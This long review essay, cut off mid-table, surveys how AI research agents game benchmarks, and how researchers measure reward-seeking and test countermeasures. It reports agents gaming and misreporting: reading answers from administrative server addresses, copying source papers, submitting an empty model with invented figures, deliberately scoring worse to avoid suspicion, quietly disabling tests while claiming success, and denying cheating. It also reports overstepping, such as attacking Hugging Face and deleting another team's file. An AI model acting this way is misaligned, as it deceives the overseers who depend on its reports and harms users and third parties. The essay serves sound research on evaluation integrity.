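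A separate language model audited every run hourly. The company stopped using it after hundreds of reports had found no cheating. That result calls for some caution because monitors miss shortcuts, as HackBench shows, but here the protected scoring had already blocked the easiest ways to cheat. Without internet access, Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, which is 82 percent of the way to the human record of 2,600. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

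Knowing how the score worked helped the agents do better research. Prime Intellect had given them a slightly high estimate of the noise between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. In 42, it also found that the same recipe on the same seed gives slightly different losses, because the processors' calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller improvements by comparing two recipes on the same seed. An agent trying to pass by luck would also need to understand the noise this well.

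### When the agent builds the measure

In AutoBenchmark, another part of Li and colleagues' work, the agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, writes a benchmark of ten research tasks and the criteria for grading them. Other agents, called solvers, attempt the tasks, and the first agent revises the tasks over ten rounds. A good benchmark is difficult, so low solver scores count as progress.

The agent could easily get low scores by making the tasks impossible, so it must supply a solution that earns at least 0.9 out of 1 from its own grader. A language model also judges whether each version is correct, feasible and useful, among other criteria, and later versions cannot build on rejected ones. In one run, the fifth version failed on feasibility, though selecting by score alone would have kept it because its score, 47.4 out of 100, was the lowest so far.

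Tasks might also be hard only for the particular solvers used in the loop. Li and colleagues therefore tested the benchmarks on solvers whose results the agent never saw, which gave them a hidden score. These are the results for a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms, along with a run in which the agent chose its own subject:

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 (in the loop) | Nemotron (outside it) | Claude Opus 5 (outside it) |
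|---|---|---|---|
| None, agent chose the subject | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The tasks in the last row were also hard for both outside solvers, though less so for Opus 5. Each result comes from a single run of ten tasks, so small differences mean little.

Without help, the agent produced tests that were too easy, the opposite of the failure its incentive suggested. The judge's comments on various versions partly explain why. In one version, the solver could read files that gave away the answers. Another relied on bugs so well known that the solvers had probably memorised the solutions. The agent had also cited a textbook chapter as a source when the file it had saved was a university home page, a defect that would not show up in the scores.

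Muse Spark 1.1 was also the judge, so the same model wrote, attempted and approved the tasks. Comparing results with outside solvers can show whether the tasks are difficult only for that model, but not whether they measure anything worth measuring. In these experiments, the most effective way to address that second problem was to have people specify what to test and which sources to use.

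## Simulated laboratories and the gap between score and discovery

In a simulated laboratory, an agent investigates a problem whose answer the designers already know. They hide a law or a dataset, let the agent run experiments within a budget, and score the conclusion it reports. The score is usually a proxy for the ability to find things out by experiment, but an agent may raise it by finding the answer elsewhere or by reaching a good result without understanding it. The designers can check for this because they know the answer, which is much harder to do when research agents work on open machine-learning problems.

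### Designing drones under a hidden law

In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents design drones. The agent sets the protection level of seven components, such as the engine and the antenna. Hidden equations determine how weather, enemy detection and damage affect each drone's chance of surviving a mission. The agent can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, and it sees damage only on those that return. It then submits a report and a final design, which the program tests on 1,000 drones.

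In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Surviving drones therefore tend to have damaged antennas. An agent that sees only survivors may conclude that antennas need more protection, even though the best design gives them very little.

The best of 30 models averaged 68.0 percent survival, while the best possible designs reach 78 to 85 percent. The reports were worse. Language models graded them on three criteria for causal reasoning, and 87 to 92 percent of sessions scored zero on each. In a second family of scenarios, only two runs came close to the best possible survival rate, and neither earned any credit for causal reasoning. Trial and error can produce a good drone, so even when an agent takes no shortcut, its survival rate is weak evidence that it has discovered anything.

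### Clues in an experiment's name

Some agents looked for the answer instead of experimenting. Chen and colleagues noticed that the agents seemed to know too much in several reports, and traced this to the interface that agents used to send commands, which returned each experiment's internal name, such as "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift". One agent concluded from this name alone that the environment would shift between the exploration stage and the final test.

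That agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had its own command line. It also listed every address on the simulator's server and called administrative ones that returned the true settings. In some sessions it tried to reset the game after a failed final submission. The search did not always help, because the agent often ran out of steps before submitting a valid design.

Thirteen models repeated the hidden name in their final reports in 20 to 62 percent of trials. Survival on those trials averaged 18.5 percentage points higher than after Chen and colleagues hid the names and closed the administrative addresses. For GLM-5.1, survival was 94 percent on those trials and 66 percent after the changes. If the best possible designs reach 78 to 85 percent, knowing the scenario can't fully explain the 94 percent. Some agents may also have used the administrative addresses.

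### How much a shortcut adds to a score

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, measure the effect of a shortcut by comparing two scores on the same task:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score without it. To get S_intended, the researchers can repair the flaw and repeat the run, or use comparable runs that did not take the shortcut. They also check that the flaw led the grader to award credit, so a run doesn't count as an exploit if the agent ignored an answer left in its workspace.

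Five cases had a usable comparison, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Benchmark | Shortcut | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the grading procedure | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Error messages from over 400 submissions revealed the hidden targets | 0.835 |
| MLS-Bench | The data listed causes before their effects | 0.621 |
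| Frontier Science | The agent found the paper behind the task | 0.447 |

In the WildClawBench case, the agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary. The grader caused the whole gap, and the agent had not tried to exploit anything.

The MLS-Bench task was to work out from data which variables cause which. The simulator generated causes before effects and listed the variables in that order. An agent that allowed each variable to depend only on earlier ones therefore got the direction of every causal link without having to infer it from the data, and the score rose from 0.018 to 0.639. In the submitted code, this restriction looked like an ordinary modelling assumption. Shuffling the variables would remove the shortcut.

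These gaps show how large the distortion can be, but not how common it is. Shao and colleagues constructed the MLS-Bench case as a probe and could calculate G only where a comparison score existed.

Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark of scientific research tasks, gives better evidence of how often agents use shortcuts. Some of the tasks have solutions in published papers. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 together passed 494 of 960 attempts. An audit by Shao and colleagues found a shortcut that inflated the score in 331 of the passing runs, or 67 percent. Usually the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. The audit used a language model as judge. On a human-labelled sample, the judge correctly identified 29 of 38 copied answers and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine derivations.

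Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403, a gap of 0.447. If the paper explains the whole gap, it accounts for slightly over half of the score in the matching runs. However, the agents' own searches determined which group each run fell into. If agents that search persistently also reason more carefully, part of the gap would remain without the paper. Rerunning the same agents with the paper blocked would give a cleaner estimate.

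Searching the literature is good scientific practice, but it counts as a shortcut here because people read the score as evidence that an agent can derive a result. An agent that depends on finding the result in a paper will fail when no such paper exists.

### Inviting an agent to exploit the laboratory

In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) tried to design tasks that an agent can solve only by running experiments. Most of the 52 tasks come from a real laboratory's records, cut off before they reveal the answer. The agent requests experiments in ordinary language from a second language model that plays the laboratory. This model returns recorded readings where they exist and otherwise runs calculators built from the laboratory's data. A third model compares the agent's report with the hidden answer.

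The model that simulates the laboratory needs access to the answer because its readings must agree with it. An obvious exploit is for the agent to ask the model for the answer instead of running experiments.

Wan and Zhu tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on four tasks, using three arms:

- In the honest arm, the agent received the ordinary task.
- In the exploit arm, it also learned that the laboratory was a simulation, that its score depended on a hidden answer, and that it was free to exploit any weakness.
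- In the flaw-finding arm, its main job was to look for errors in the simulation.

The laboratory model received the same task in every arm, and the judge did not know which arm a report came from.

The exploit arm produced nine attempts, and all failed. In seven, the agent asked the laboratory staff for something it was not supposed to have, such as the conclusion, the answer key or events after the cutoff. In another, it requested a setting outside the recorded ones, and in the last, it listed settings as a range. The laboratory model refuses to give hints or discuss later events. If an agent asks whether the cause is X, the model replies only that this needs an experimental test. The calculators also reject some requests. After these refusals, the agent solved the tasks normally.

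Nine failures are limited evidence, because if each attempt had an independent 28 percent chance of success, all nine would still fail about 5 percent of the time. The attempts were also unsophisticated. The software that scans replies for leaked answers never had to intervene, and no run searched the web, so the experiment barely tested those safeguards.

Two other checks by Wan and Zhu are more convincing. In the first, they removed the experiment budget from 33 tasks whose starting material lacked the decisive data. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash passed none of them, although at least one agent passed 28 of the same tasks with the normal budget. In the second, they changed the hidden truth in 11 cases without changing the starting material. An agent that remembered the original study would have given the old answer, but in 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion followed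 the new truth.

### Prediction, recovery and explanation

After designers close the shortcuts, they still have to choose what to score. They can score an agent's predictions of new measurements, the law or values it recovers, or its explanation.

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) collected all three from the same runs. An agent heats a plate of unknown material, fits a supplied simulator to the temperatures and reports three properties, including how easily heat flows through the plate. It also predicts a measurement it is not allowed to make, with up to three times the permitted heating power and duration. In some tasks the simulator leaves out part of the physics, such as a glued joint in the plate.

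For each property, the agent gives a range that it is 95 percent sure contains the true value. The score, where lower is better, is:

width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

Both are measured on a logarithmic scale. If the true value is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, a vague range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a confident but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. An agent gets the lowest, and therefore best, average score by reporting its honest 95 percent range, so it gains nothing by exaggerating or hiding its uncertainty.

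The table covers tasks where the simulator lacked some physics, with each model at its default settings:

| Model | Hidden measurement inside the predicted range | True properties inside the reported ranges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 49% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67% | 22% |

Scoring the prediction alone would have ranked Opus and Haiku level with Astra. A wrong property value can compensate for missing physics, so the predicted temperatures can still be accurate. In the glued-joint example, the best fit looked nearly perfect, but its conductivity was 12 percent too low. Opus improved to 97 percent at a higher reasoning setting, so the table does not show the limit of its ability.

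Scoring the explanation would have been misleading in a different way. When Opus named the missing effect, its ranges contained the true values only 77 percent of the time, while Astra's ranges contained them 82 percent of the time even when it did not name the effect. Weston and colleagues explain that Astra often designed experiments in which the faulty simulator was accurate, for instance by heating the plate gently.

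An explanation can also misdescribe the agent's own work. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on designing computer hardware, using simulators to measure the hardware's performance. An agent using Gemma 4 31B designed a branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which way a program will go at each decision point. The agent's design document described a Gshare predictor with a single table of past behaviour, but the submitted code was a tournament predictor, which chooses between a Gshare table and a simpler one. The simulator measured the code correctly, but anyone who relied on the document would have credited the wrong mechanism.

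That mismatch comes from a single run. Wang and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the starter code unchanged in two of six programming tasks where it had no feedback from a simulator.

Agents' explanations are still worth collecting. In *CausalGame*, Chen and colleagues found that designs with survival rates of 75 to 85 percent during exploration did 4.5 points worse on average in the final test, as expected when an agent picks the best of several noisy results. But when the agent's report earned full marks for causal reasoning, the design did 3.0 points better. Agents' claims of success were less useful, since in 39 sessions the agent made one for a design that fell clearly short of the target.

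### Scoring against a published result

Many research benchmarks start from a published paper, so a simple way to score an agent is to measure how close its number is to the paper's. Under this method, an agent can get a perfect score by looking up the published number, and an agent that improves on the paper loses marks.

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, avoid this in Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 papers converted into runnable research tasks. For each paper, other agents first reproduce the published method. The agent under test then earns credit for its gain over that reproduction:

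score = 100 × Σ wδ / (σb)

For each metric, δ is the gain over the reproduced method, w is the metric's weight, and σ is how much a fixed group of leading models varied on it. Copying the paper's method therefore earns zero. The constant b scales scores so that the group's average absolute score is 100.

This moves the problem to the agents that build the tasks. They must match the paper's reported results within a small margin, which gives them an incentive to adjust a reproduction until its numbers match, although separate agents audit their work. The builders may also shrink an experiment to save computation. On ten of the tasks that needed less computation, models beat the reproduced method in 84 percent of attempts when they could start from its code and in 74 percent when they could not. A small reproduction is easier to beat than the original study, and a method that wins at a small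 scale may not win at full size.

Lu and colleagues also keep half of the evaluation hidden, but the final score averages the hidden and visible halves. A method that gains 20 points on the visible half and nothing on the hidden half still gains 10 overall. Reporting the halves separately would make such overfitting easy to see.

### Whether a single score discards anomalies

One argument against scoring research with a single number is that discoveries often begin with a reading that doesn't fit, and the number can hide it. Suppose one model misses each of 100 readings by 1 unit, while another fits 99 exactly and misses the last by 10. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but only the second result points to something specific to investigate. An agent that works only for the score has no reason to follow up the odd reading unless doing so would raise the score. The circuit that picked up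 radio waves scored well as an oscillator, and people discovered it was a new kind of sensor only by examining it.

The agent still sees every reading, however few numbers the grader uses. A good scoring rule penalizes an agent for ignoring the readings that matter. In the glued-joint example, the errors in the fit formed a pattern and reached about 25 times the noise. An agent that overlooks this is likely to report the wrong conductivity with too much confidence, which lowers its score. *TwinLab-Bench* penalizes the same mistake. Of 16 runs in which Opus 5.5 scored zero on tasks that needed experiments, 7 failed because the model accepted an explanation without testing it.

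The reply works for anomalies that designers have planned or already understand. It doesn't help with a surprise that has no bearing on the planned answer, because a score based on that answer gives no credit for it. Asking agents to list anomalies separately would preserve more of them, but someone would have to sort the list. In Wan and Zhu's flaw-finding arm, Opus reported 39 flaws in the simulation, of which 13 were real, 11 were acceptable limits and 15 were false alarms. On two tasks, it reported a flaw that was actually the evidence the designers had included to distinguish the right explanation from the wrong ones.

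### Results that a program can verify

Some problems need no hidden answer because a program can check the result directly. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2024) describes FunSearch, which uses a language model to write programs. An evaluator runs and scores them, and the best ones are added to the model's prompt as examples.

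The cap set problem is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Each coordinate can be 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. FunSearch found a valid set of 512, and the previous record was 496. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can verify the set by checking that the third point for each of its 130,816 pairs is not in the set.

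In FunSearch's search for large sets, the score is the size of a valid set, which is what the mathematicians wanted to increase, so even a program that raises the score in a strange way has found a larger set. FunSearch also looked for rules for packing items into bins, but there the evaluator could only try each rule on sample problems. A rule could do well on the samples and badly on other problems, as with any benchmark.

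Proof checkers extend this kind of verification to general theorems. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, and the proof checker Lean certified the proof. Lean confirms that every step follows from the definitions and accepted axioms, so unless someone has tampered with the checker, an agent cannot pass with an argument that only looks convincing.

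Lean can't confirm that a formal statement means what people intended. Suppose someone formalises a theorem about networks and mistypes a condition so that no network satisfies it. The theorem is then true because it applies to no networks, and Lean will accept a very short proof. A formula copied from a textbook may also mean something different in Lean, where 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers. An agent searching hard for a proof is likely to benefit from such mistakes, since they can make a difficult statement easy to prove.

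People therefore still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the original problem. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, though it can be difficult when the definitions are new. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that human experts have also gone through the proof of that conjecture and understood it.

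## Do agents know they are cheating, and does capability make it worse?

When o3 copied METR's reference model instead of training its own, it may have misread the task and thought copying was a legitimate solution. It may have repeated behavior that earned reward in training. Or it may have been pursuing the score itself and expected the grader to accept the copy.

How to stop the behaviour depends on its cause. A clearer prompt should correct a misreading but may do little about a habit, and an agent that pursues the score will look for another way to raise it.

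### How to tell the explanations apart

A single run rarely shows whether an agent knows it is cheating, because different explanations can produce the same commands. Changing something and checking whether the shortcut persists helps.

| Explanation | After a clear rule against the shortcut | After the agent learns that the grader rewards something else |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The shortcut stops | Little change, unless the news alters its idea of the task |
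| Habit | The shortcut may continue, mainly in tasks that resemble training | The shortcut continues |
| Pursuit of the score | The shortcut continues if it still pays | The agent does what the grader now rewards |

Agents have often cheated despite clear rules, which is evidence against misunderstood instructions as the main explanation. In METR's 2025 prompt trial, o3 took shortcuts in most runs under every wording tested. *BAITBENCH*, which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, classified 57.1 percent of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. Prompts that drew attention to the validity of the result lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

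The warning that cheating would lead to disqualification worked much better on o3. An agent pursuing the score should respond to such a warning, but an agent that had not realised how serious the designers were about the rule might also respond.

An agent could know that a shortcut is invalid and still take it out of habit, so whether it knows is a separate question from why it acts.

### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

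People often assume that an agent trained on reward will want reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The argument rests on what reward does during training. In a simple policy-gradient method, after the agent takes action a in state s and receives reward R, training changes the policy's parameters θ as follows:

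change in θ = learning rate × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction that makes the action more likely, and R sets the size of the step. R need not be an input to the policy, so the agent may have no representation of it. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, even if that computation had nothing to do with reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin and it learned to run to the right. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent could earn the reward by running right, without learning to pursue either the coin or the reward.

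Several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts OpenAI's explanation. A reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs about such creatures. OpenAI then used outputs from the resulting models to train new ones, which spread the habit. This explains the later models' habit without assuming that they mentioned goblins to please a grader.

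Turner argued that training on reward does not by itself make an agent value reward, but did not rule out that an agent could come to value it. The argument is weakest for agents that plan by predicting the reward of several courses of action and choosing the one with the highest, since these agents do aim at predicted reward.

It is also less reassuring for language models than for the agent in the coin game. A language model has read about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before anyone rewards it, so it doesn't have to discover by chance that graders exist. Ajeya Cotra, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a model which understands how people train it could score best by "playing the training game", or doing whatever earns reward, even if that means deceiving the people who assign it. On this view, training could strengthen reasoning about the grader because such reasoning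 leads to reward, which is also why Turner thinks training strengthens everything else.

Højmark and colleagues expect this to happen more as training grows, because working out what a grader rewards is useful in many environments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) makes a similar prediction using a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. For a fixed amount of compute, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

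Variety could have this effect because it limits how often a trick that works in only one environment can earn reward. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, such a trick can earn reward 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each trick can earn reward at most ten times, but guessing what the grader checks can still earn reward every time. Honest work also transfers across environments, so variety favors reward-seeking over honesty only where graders reward something other than what the designers want.

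### What agents write about their shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives some evidence of what they know. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that had both an honest solution and shortcuts. Among models with visible reasoning, 72 percent of the shortcut episodes included an explicit rationale.

That figure is not the share of agents that knew they were cheating. In one episode, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It noticed a metadata folder that the instructions had not mentioned and copied the answers from it, which took two commands instead of about eight. In similar episodes, models described checking such a folder first as more efficient. An agent could reasonably think that a metadata folder next to the log was there to be used.

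In another episode that is harder to excuse, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented but plausible figures. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission given the time constraints. Thaman concludes that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero could also have understood what was wrong with inventing the figures and chosen a polite description, and we can't tell which from its written reasoning.

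Some agents write that a shortcut is invalid. *BAITBENCH* reports that agents frequently submitted solutions they had recognised as exploits. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos run in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", a precaution that a misreading of the task would not explain.

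Agents also do this outside evaluations. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2 percent of sessions contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and around 2 percent contained severe cases of evading monitoring. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. In one session, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests.

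Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, most would not admit to cheating when asked. A denial may be an attempt to hide the cheating, but a model's later account of its behaviour may also be inaccurate about what caused it.

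A model's failure to mention its grader is also weak evidence that it is unaware of being graded. The other 28 percent of Thaman's episodes had no stated rationale. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of o3 from different stages of training, and the models discussed their graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is better evidence that the representation influenced what the model did.

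### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An honest model and a reward-seeking one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the designers want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards would change how it acts.

To give models a new belief, the team trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what various parties prefer. The documents did not show AI models acting on those preferences, so the trained models had no behaviour to imitate. The team could not simply put the belief in the prompt, because models may recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

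Early trials taught the preference of one party at a time, and they failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The final design therefore sets two parties against each other and uses two copies of the same model:

- One copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops.
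- The other copy learns the reverse.

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. The 50-point difference measures how much the model favors the grader. A general tendency to write comprehensions would raise both figures, so it cancels out of the difference. To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

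They then applied it to versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over other parties rose during training. Results for pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

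| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards completing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In each row, the documents described OpenAI's leadership and the grader as having opposite preferences. When the grader was said to reward completion, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high for the earlier version and about 68 times as high for the later one.

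Pursuit of the score fits this result best, in the limited sense that beliefs about the grader guided the model's choice. A fixed habit of breaking promises can't explain it, because both copies in each row had the same training history until they read the documents. A misreading is also unlikely, since the model's reasoning often acknowledged the conflict. Turner could accept this explanation, because reward can strengthen a tendency to consult beliefs about the grader. The experiment doesn't show whether the model values reward for its own sake or satisfies graders for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues deliberately wrote their definition to cover both.

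The percentages don't measure o3's normal rate of dishonesty. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises, probably because they kept mentioning honesty. These versions also lacked the safety training that the released o3 went through. The rise in grader-following varied between evaluations, all of which involved coding or similar tasks. A separate experiment does connect the measure to cheating. Training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

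### Capability and the rate of cheating

Before language-model agents became common, the standard evidence on the effect of capability came from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated environments and varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, and the detail of their observations and actions. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

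The change was sometimes abrupt. In the traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues later used, agents blocked the on-ramp only when their networks exceeded a certain size, and the true reward then fell sharply. Testing only smaller networks would not have revealed the problem.

Pan and colleagues trained their agents directly on the flawed reward, whereas a language model usually first encounters a benchmark's scoring rule during the test. In that case, more capability could help the model cheat or make cheating unnecessary. Rogero compares four sources and calls the results mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tests that no honest solution can pass, and *SpecBench* (2026) tests agents on long coding tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited runs on existing coding benchmarks. METR looked for cheating while measuring the length of software tasks that models can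 complete.

| Source | What it found about more capable models |
|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | They cheat more, except for Claude models |
| Cursor | They generally cheat more, except for GPT models |
| SpecBench | They cheat less overall |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same set-up |

The METR result concerns one model, so it says little about a trend. The others do conflict, but they could all be right, because difficulty alone can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose agents cheat only when they are stuck, and use half the shortcuts they find:

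| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gets stuck on ordinary tasks | 60% | 20% |
| Finds the shortcut | 40% | 80% |
| Uses a shortcut it has found | 50% | 50% |
| Cheats on ordinary tasks | 12% | 8% |
| Cheats on impossible tasks | 20% | 40% |

The stronger model cheats less on ordinary tasks because it gets stuck less often. On impossible tasks both models always get stuck, and the stronger one cheats more because it is better at finding shortcuts. These numbers are invented, and they assume that both models are equally willing to cheat.

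Thaman's results support the claim about difficulty. Harder versions of the tasks had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 commands per successful solution instead of 12. Every model cheated more often on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Claude's increase is small enough that it could be chance. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, cheating jumped at the fifth step, the first where agents could not check their own work.

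These results also suggest that how developers train a model matters at least as much as how capable it is. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had similar success rates, at 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but Opus never took a shortcut on the standard versions of the tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training on text. V3, which developers then trained mainly on example answers, took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of runs, compared with 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, which they trained with reinforcement learning. Their success rates were closer, at 77.8 and 81.2 percent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap in shortcuts.

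Definitions of cheating also differ. Cursor counted successes in which the agent had retrieved a known solution, and its auditing model classified 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on one benchmark that way. An agent that is better at searching will look worse by this measure even if it is no more prone to deception. ImpossibleBench counts any pass as cheating, so no one has to judge the agent's method.

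When a person or model has to judge whether an agent cheated, detection can affect the measured trend between capability and cheating, because a weak model's clumsy shortcuts may be easier to spot than a strong model's subtle ones. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This makes the count more trustworthy, but it can't measure how often agents use exploits that nobody planted.

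The choice of runs and denominator can change a measured cheating rate by a large factor. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating made up 15.4 percent of all attempts and 37.1 percent of passes. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark, and another study had found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The different denominators explain only a small part of this spread. Differences in the models, their internet access and the thoroughness of the audits could explain the rest.

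Rogero is more confident that capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on the test. A cheating rate that counts each case once gives such an attack the same weight as a copied answer.

### Lower rates in the newest models

Some of the newest models cheat much less often in independent tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller ranking, in which the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

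| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The fall in cheating from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that capability makes cheating more common. But Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios, so the result depends heavily on which ones it chose. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

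Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broad, covering both tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries. In one example of crossing boundaries, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. The company keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios look like tests. It pays for the public evaluations itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

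A model might behave better when it thinks someone is measuring its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a task with a planted shortcut, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

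Fable 5.2 may know which behaviour counts as cheating and avoid it when it expects scrutiny. The added line may instead have clarified what the designers wanted, though its small effect on Fable 5.1 would then be odd. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

On a wider set of tasks with planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent, although the two tie in Gray Swan's ranking. When peralice tried an ordinary programming task whose grader had an accidental flaw, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw. Its low rate on planted shortcuts may therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior when a flaw is accidental and nothing suggests a test.

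## Which countermeasures have been tested

Designers can change the measure, the pressure on it, the agent's instructions or the way training treats shortcuts.

| What changes | Remedy | Variant it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | Test the winner again on new questions | Regressional |
| The measure | Add a measure with different errors | Extremal and causal |
| The measure | Hide a score from the agent, or close a known loophole | Causal and adversarial |
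| The pressure | Stop early, or choose at random among good options | Extremal |
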